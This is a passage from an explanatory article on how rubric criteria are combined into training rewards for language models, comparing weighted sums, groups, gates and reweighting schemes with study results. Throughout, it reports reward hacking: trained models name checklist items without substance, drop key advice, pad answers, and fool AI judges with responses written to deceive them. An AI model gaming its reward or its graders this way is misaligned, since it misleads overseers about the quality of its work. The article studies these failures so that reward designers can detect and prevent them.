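$$\text{weighted sum: } \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} \qquad\qquad \text{groups: } \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

With 30 equally weighted criteria in groups of six, meeting one criterion adds 0.033 to the score under the weighted sum. If a group instead earns credit only when all six criteria are met, and the model meets each of the other five 90% of the time, meeting the sixth adds an average of 0.118, more than three times as much. If the model meets each of the others only half the time, the sixth adds 0.006, so a stray reminder that meets one criterion is worth almost nothing.

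The researchers checked the argument before training anything by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. They tested the weighted sum, the same criteria in groups, and their own method, ProRubric. ProRubric has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, and rewrite each group as a short description. It also adds a failure clause to each group, which is a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

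| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer scores about six points higher if it drops its most important advice and names one more item. Grouping removes the reward for naming the item, and the failure clauses heavily penalize the needless test. But deleting the key advice lowers the score only a little under all three methods. Even with ProRubric, the loss of 2.2 is no larger than the apparent gain from naming an item, probably because an answer whose group has already failed loses no more points when it gets worse.

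### Changing only how the criteria combine

These are the results after training. Each trained figure is an average over three runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
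| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the wording of the criteria unchanged, grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single score for the list recovered nearly 40%. Larger weights for critical criteria didn't help. A lower length limit made the answers 42% shorter but didn't help either, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. ProRubric did no better here than the single score, which is much simpler to set up. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did about as well (36.3), so all-or-nothing scoring isn't essential. The only feature the successful versions share is that no criterion earns credit entirely on its own.

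All of them stayed far below the untrained model. ProRubric still adds across groups, and its answers were still three times as long as the originals.

Other changes helped more. With a moderate penalty for moving the model away from its starting point, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored only 27.9 and 27.7. Adding a single criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, raised the weighted sum to 34.2 and ProRubric to 43.1. That criterion is almost the same as the doctors' criteria, so the gain partly reflects training for the test, but it does show that a missing criterion can matter as much as a bad formula.

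The model with the best appropriateness score, 66.3, was trained without a reward. The researchers trained it to imitate published responses, each the best of six by rubric score. Its HealthBench score was about level with ProRubric's. Imitation lowered performance elsewhere, including by 5.7 points on a medical exam. Still, the same kind of rubric did much less harm when used to select examples than when used as a training target.

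### Where adding did less damage

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other fields, with a general measure of appropriateness that suits all of them. The table gives the change from the untrained model:

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| General dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medicine was affected most because its criteria often require only that an answer mention an item. Naming an item in a medical answer received 32% as much credit as adding real but unrequested content. In science, where a criterion might require a derivation, naming an item usually received no credit. Adding correct but unrequested content still did, though, and the answers became less focused. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered little, perhaps because each one is already demanding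 and a judge has trouble checking several at once.

Whether the longer science answers were worse is partly a matter of taste. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the trained model in nearly every decided pair, and the other preferred the untrained model in 90%. The judges seem to weigh completeness against length differently. Nobody has explained why writing improved. The science rubrics also averaged only 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 for the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the field from that of the rubric.

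The medical result is a reason to be careful with criteria such as "mentions an occasion for using it" in the bottle example. A model can meet ten such criteria by adding ten short phrases, but those phrases push the response over the word limit.

### A gate in a full training system

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate to train a model that answers questions about pictures, such as charts and geometry problems. Their rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional. A program checks whatever it can, after a language model has extracted the relevant value from the answer, and an AI judge scores the rest as 0, 0.5 or 1. The content gate is:

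$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if at least one essential criterion scores below } 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if at least two essential criteria score from } 0.5 \text{ up to, but not including, } 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The final reward is the weighted sum multiplied by $m$ and by a second gate, which cancels the reward if the response has a fault such as endless repetition. The formula tolerates one partial success on an essential criterion, but not two.

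The gate depends partly on how an answer compares with others, because the system first stretches the scores within each batch of answers to the same question. If all the answers pass a graded criterion, the weakest gets 0.5 and the strongest gets 1. An answer that passes two essential criteria but is the weakest in its batch on both therefore loses all its reward. Stretching the scores makes differences between good answers easier to learn from, but it doesn't provide the fixed minimum that a cut-off rule requires.

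Yu and colleagues compared their system with training that checked only the final answer. On three sets of training data, the average over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2, while the untrained model scored 73.5. The comparison introduced the gate, finer criteria and a specially trained judge all at once, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

### Equal weights that don't count equally

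A team that wants a trade-off between criteria can combine their labels in a weighted sum, but a criterion's actual influence on training may differ from its assigned weight. One reason is that models master easy criteria early. Once every answer is fluent, fluency needs little further attention, but small differences in it can still outweigh a missed instruction.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, move weight towards the criteria that the model's better answers still fail. For each batch, they estimate $P_k$, how fully those answers already meet criterion $k$, from 0 to 1, and recalculate its weight:

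$$w_k^{\text{new}} \propto w_k \, (1 - P_k + \epsilon)^2$$

The small constant ε stops a weight from falling to zero. If tone is at 0.9 and the word limit at 0.6, their equal weights become about 6% and 94%. In one example, the prompt required first-person role play. The fixed weights favoured a fluent, detailed answer that wasn't in the first person, while the new weights favoured one that was.

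On three models, the average over six benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than with the best fixed weights. For the smallest model on general prompts, the pass rate on the hardest criteria rose from 39% to 47%, and answers got shorter. But the formula weights criteria by how often the model fails them, not by how much they matter, so a trivial instruction that the model finds hard would also gain weight. The scores are still summed, so high scores on some criteria can offset a failure on another.

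Weights can also go wrong because the judge is surer about some criteria than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges whose raw score is the log-odds of answering "yes" to a criterion. It defines a criterion's gain, Δ, as the average score when an output really meets the criterion minus the average score when it doesn't. Suppose the gain is 20 for "has no exclamation marks" and 4 for "tells a buyer what they need to know", because the second is vaguer. With equal weights, the exclamation mark criterion counts five times as much as the other.

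They split the difference in reward between two outputs, $i$ and $j$, into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{criteria met}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{unequal gains}} + \text{judge's noise}$$

$S$ is the number of criteria an output meets, $K$ is the total number of criteria, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, and $Y$ is 1 if the output meets a criterion and 0 if it misses it. Unequal gains help when the better output meets the high-gain criteria and hurt when the worse output does. With Mistral-7B, a small model, as the judge, the reward ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the better output met the high-gain criteria and 86% when the worse output did.

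Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain made the reward less accurate. The share of sets of answers it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers knew the true labels. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise along with the signal. If the judge's scores vary by 3 points either way, that is 15% of a gain of 20 but 75% of a gain of 4.

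Fan and colleagues instead clip extreme scores. For each batch, they find the centre of the low scores and the centre of the high scores, then move any score outside that range to the nearest centre. This limits how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two outputs. Clipping raised the share of correctly ranked sets to 77.2%. Training on clipped scores raised a writing score from 43.3 to 52.2, while training on raw scores raised it to 45.8. Fan and colleagues define the true ranking by the number of criteria met, so their results show that clipping makes the count more accurate. They don't show that outputs should be rewarded by this count, and even an accurate count would give answer B the wrong reward.

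### Several rewards for pictures

Image developers also combine separate rewards. Qwen (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0, trained five reward models on different sets of human preferences. Three score new pictures on aesthetics, match with the prompt and portrait quality. The other two score edited pictures on whether the model made the requested change and whether it left everything else alone. The prompt-match reward penalises pictures that omit or contradict something the user specified. The team put the rewards on comparable scales and adjusted their weights during training so that no single reward would dominate.

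This is still a trade-off, in which people or a schedule adjust how much weight each label gets. The evidence for this training stage is a set of before-and-after pictures. The "after" pictures have better texture and realism, but they can't show whether the model follows prompts more closely.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRL*, avoid a weighted sum altogether. They tag each training prompt with one reward: correct objects and positions, legible lettering, or PickScore, the reward model trained on human preferences. The system compares pictures only with others under the same reward, so the three scales never have to match. One model trained on all three did almost as well as models that each trained on one:

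| Training | Objects and positions (GenEval) | Lettering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each reward | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |
| One model, three rewards | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.94 |

The untuned generator, FLUX.1-dev, scores 0.66 on GenEval, so the combined model kept nearly nine-tenths of the gain. Training for appeal evidently doesn't have to ruin training for faithfulness. But no prompt had two rewards, so training didn't test the choice between an attractive picture with the wrong number of apples and a dull one with the right number. A model might also learn which style of prompt goes with which reward. The same paper found that two earlier generators tuned by reinforcement learning lost 11 points on GenEval when a language model reworded the prompts. The researchers didn't compare their method with a weighted sum.

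### What gates cost

Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing if every answer gets the same reward. Suppose a rubric has ten essential criteria, an answer must meet all ten to pass, and the model meets each one 75% of the time, independently. Only 5.6% of answers pass, and all the answers in a batch of eight fail 63% of the time. In real training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that 63% to 66% of batches had identical rewards when all the criteria were merged into one all-or-nothing group, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

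A developer can keep some training signal among failing answers by ranking them by how close they come to passing. If two answers exceed a word limit, one with 105 words could score slightly higher than one with 140, as long as both score below every answer that passes. Ranking failures by appeal would be a mistake, since a model that rarely passes would then learn to write more appealing answers that still fail.

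A judge's mistakes also do more damage under a gate. In a weighted sum, wrongly failing one criterion out of ten removes a tenth of the reward, but under a gate it removes all of it. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right about 95.0% of criteria, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, even with about three criteria per rubric. With ten essential criteria and independent errors, 95% accuracy would leave just 60% of answers without a mistake. If the judge erred equally often on criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer would lose all its reward 40% of the time. A program that counts words makes no such errors, so the word limit is a much safer gate than "tells a buyer what they need to know".

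Giving undeserved credit is also dangerous, because training pushes the model toward responses that receive it. The same judge gave undeserved credit on 18% of criteria when responses were written to fool it, and on 11.5% when they never stated a final answer.

People also have to agree on what is essential, because a trivial instruction marked as essential counts as much in a gate as a vital one. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by having several models propose criteria and keeping those that most of the models include. Where they have a trusted reference answer, they also check that it meets every essential criterion, since any criterion it fails is wrong or unnecessary. A team writing rubrics by hand could run the same check on a few outputs that its users were happy with.

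Gates, which are hard rules that can veto an answer, did poorly in one direct comparison. Huang and colleagues included a gated version, and its average over six benchmarks was three to four points below that of an equally weighted sum on all three models. Most of those benchmarks measure general quality, so they would show a gate's loss in appeal but little of its gain in reliability. A team that needs every description to fit its page might accept the likely loss in appeal.

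### Matching the combination to the rule

The rule chosen for each instruction before labelling should decide how its label enters the reward. One rubric can use several methods:

| What the team decided | How to combine it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| More of one quality can make up for less of another | Weighted sum | How far each criterion really moves the score |
| A requirement that a program can check | Gate | How often the starting model passes |
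| A requirement that needs a reader | Gate if the judge is reliable, otherwise a group | How often the judge fails good outputs |
| Criteria that are useful only together | Group | Whether a trivial criterion could sink the group |
| Failures are tolerable up to a known rate | Constraint with a learned penalty | The failure rate on each kind of prompt |
| No agreement on weights | One judge for the whole list | Which edits raise and lower the score |

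A team that tunes on preference pairs can also drop the pairs whose labels conflict. VisionReward kept only pairs in which the winner was at least as good as the loser on every group of attributes.

For the water bottle, the word limit should be a gate, and so should accuracy if someone can reliably check the claims against the product sheet. The training signal also needs a criterion about content, because models trained only on constraint checks learn to write things like "Steel water bottle." If the judge is unsure what a buyer needs to know, that criterion can be grouped with one or two specific facts, such as the bottle's size and material. Exclamation marks and style can go into a weighted sum, with few enough style criteria that a model can't raise its score by satisfying dozens of them.

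Before training, the team should run the edit test on the finished reward. It can take 50 good descriptions, add an attractive scene that takes each one past 100 words, and check whether the reward falls. It can then delete the most useful fact from each and add a stock phrase about adventure. If either edit raises the reward, the model will probably learn to make that edit during training.
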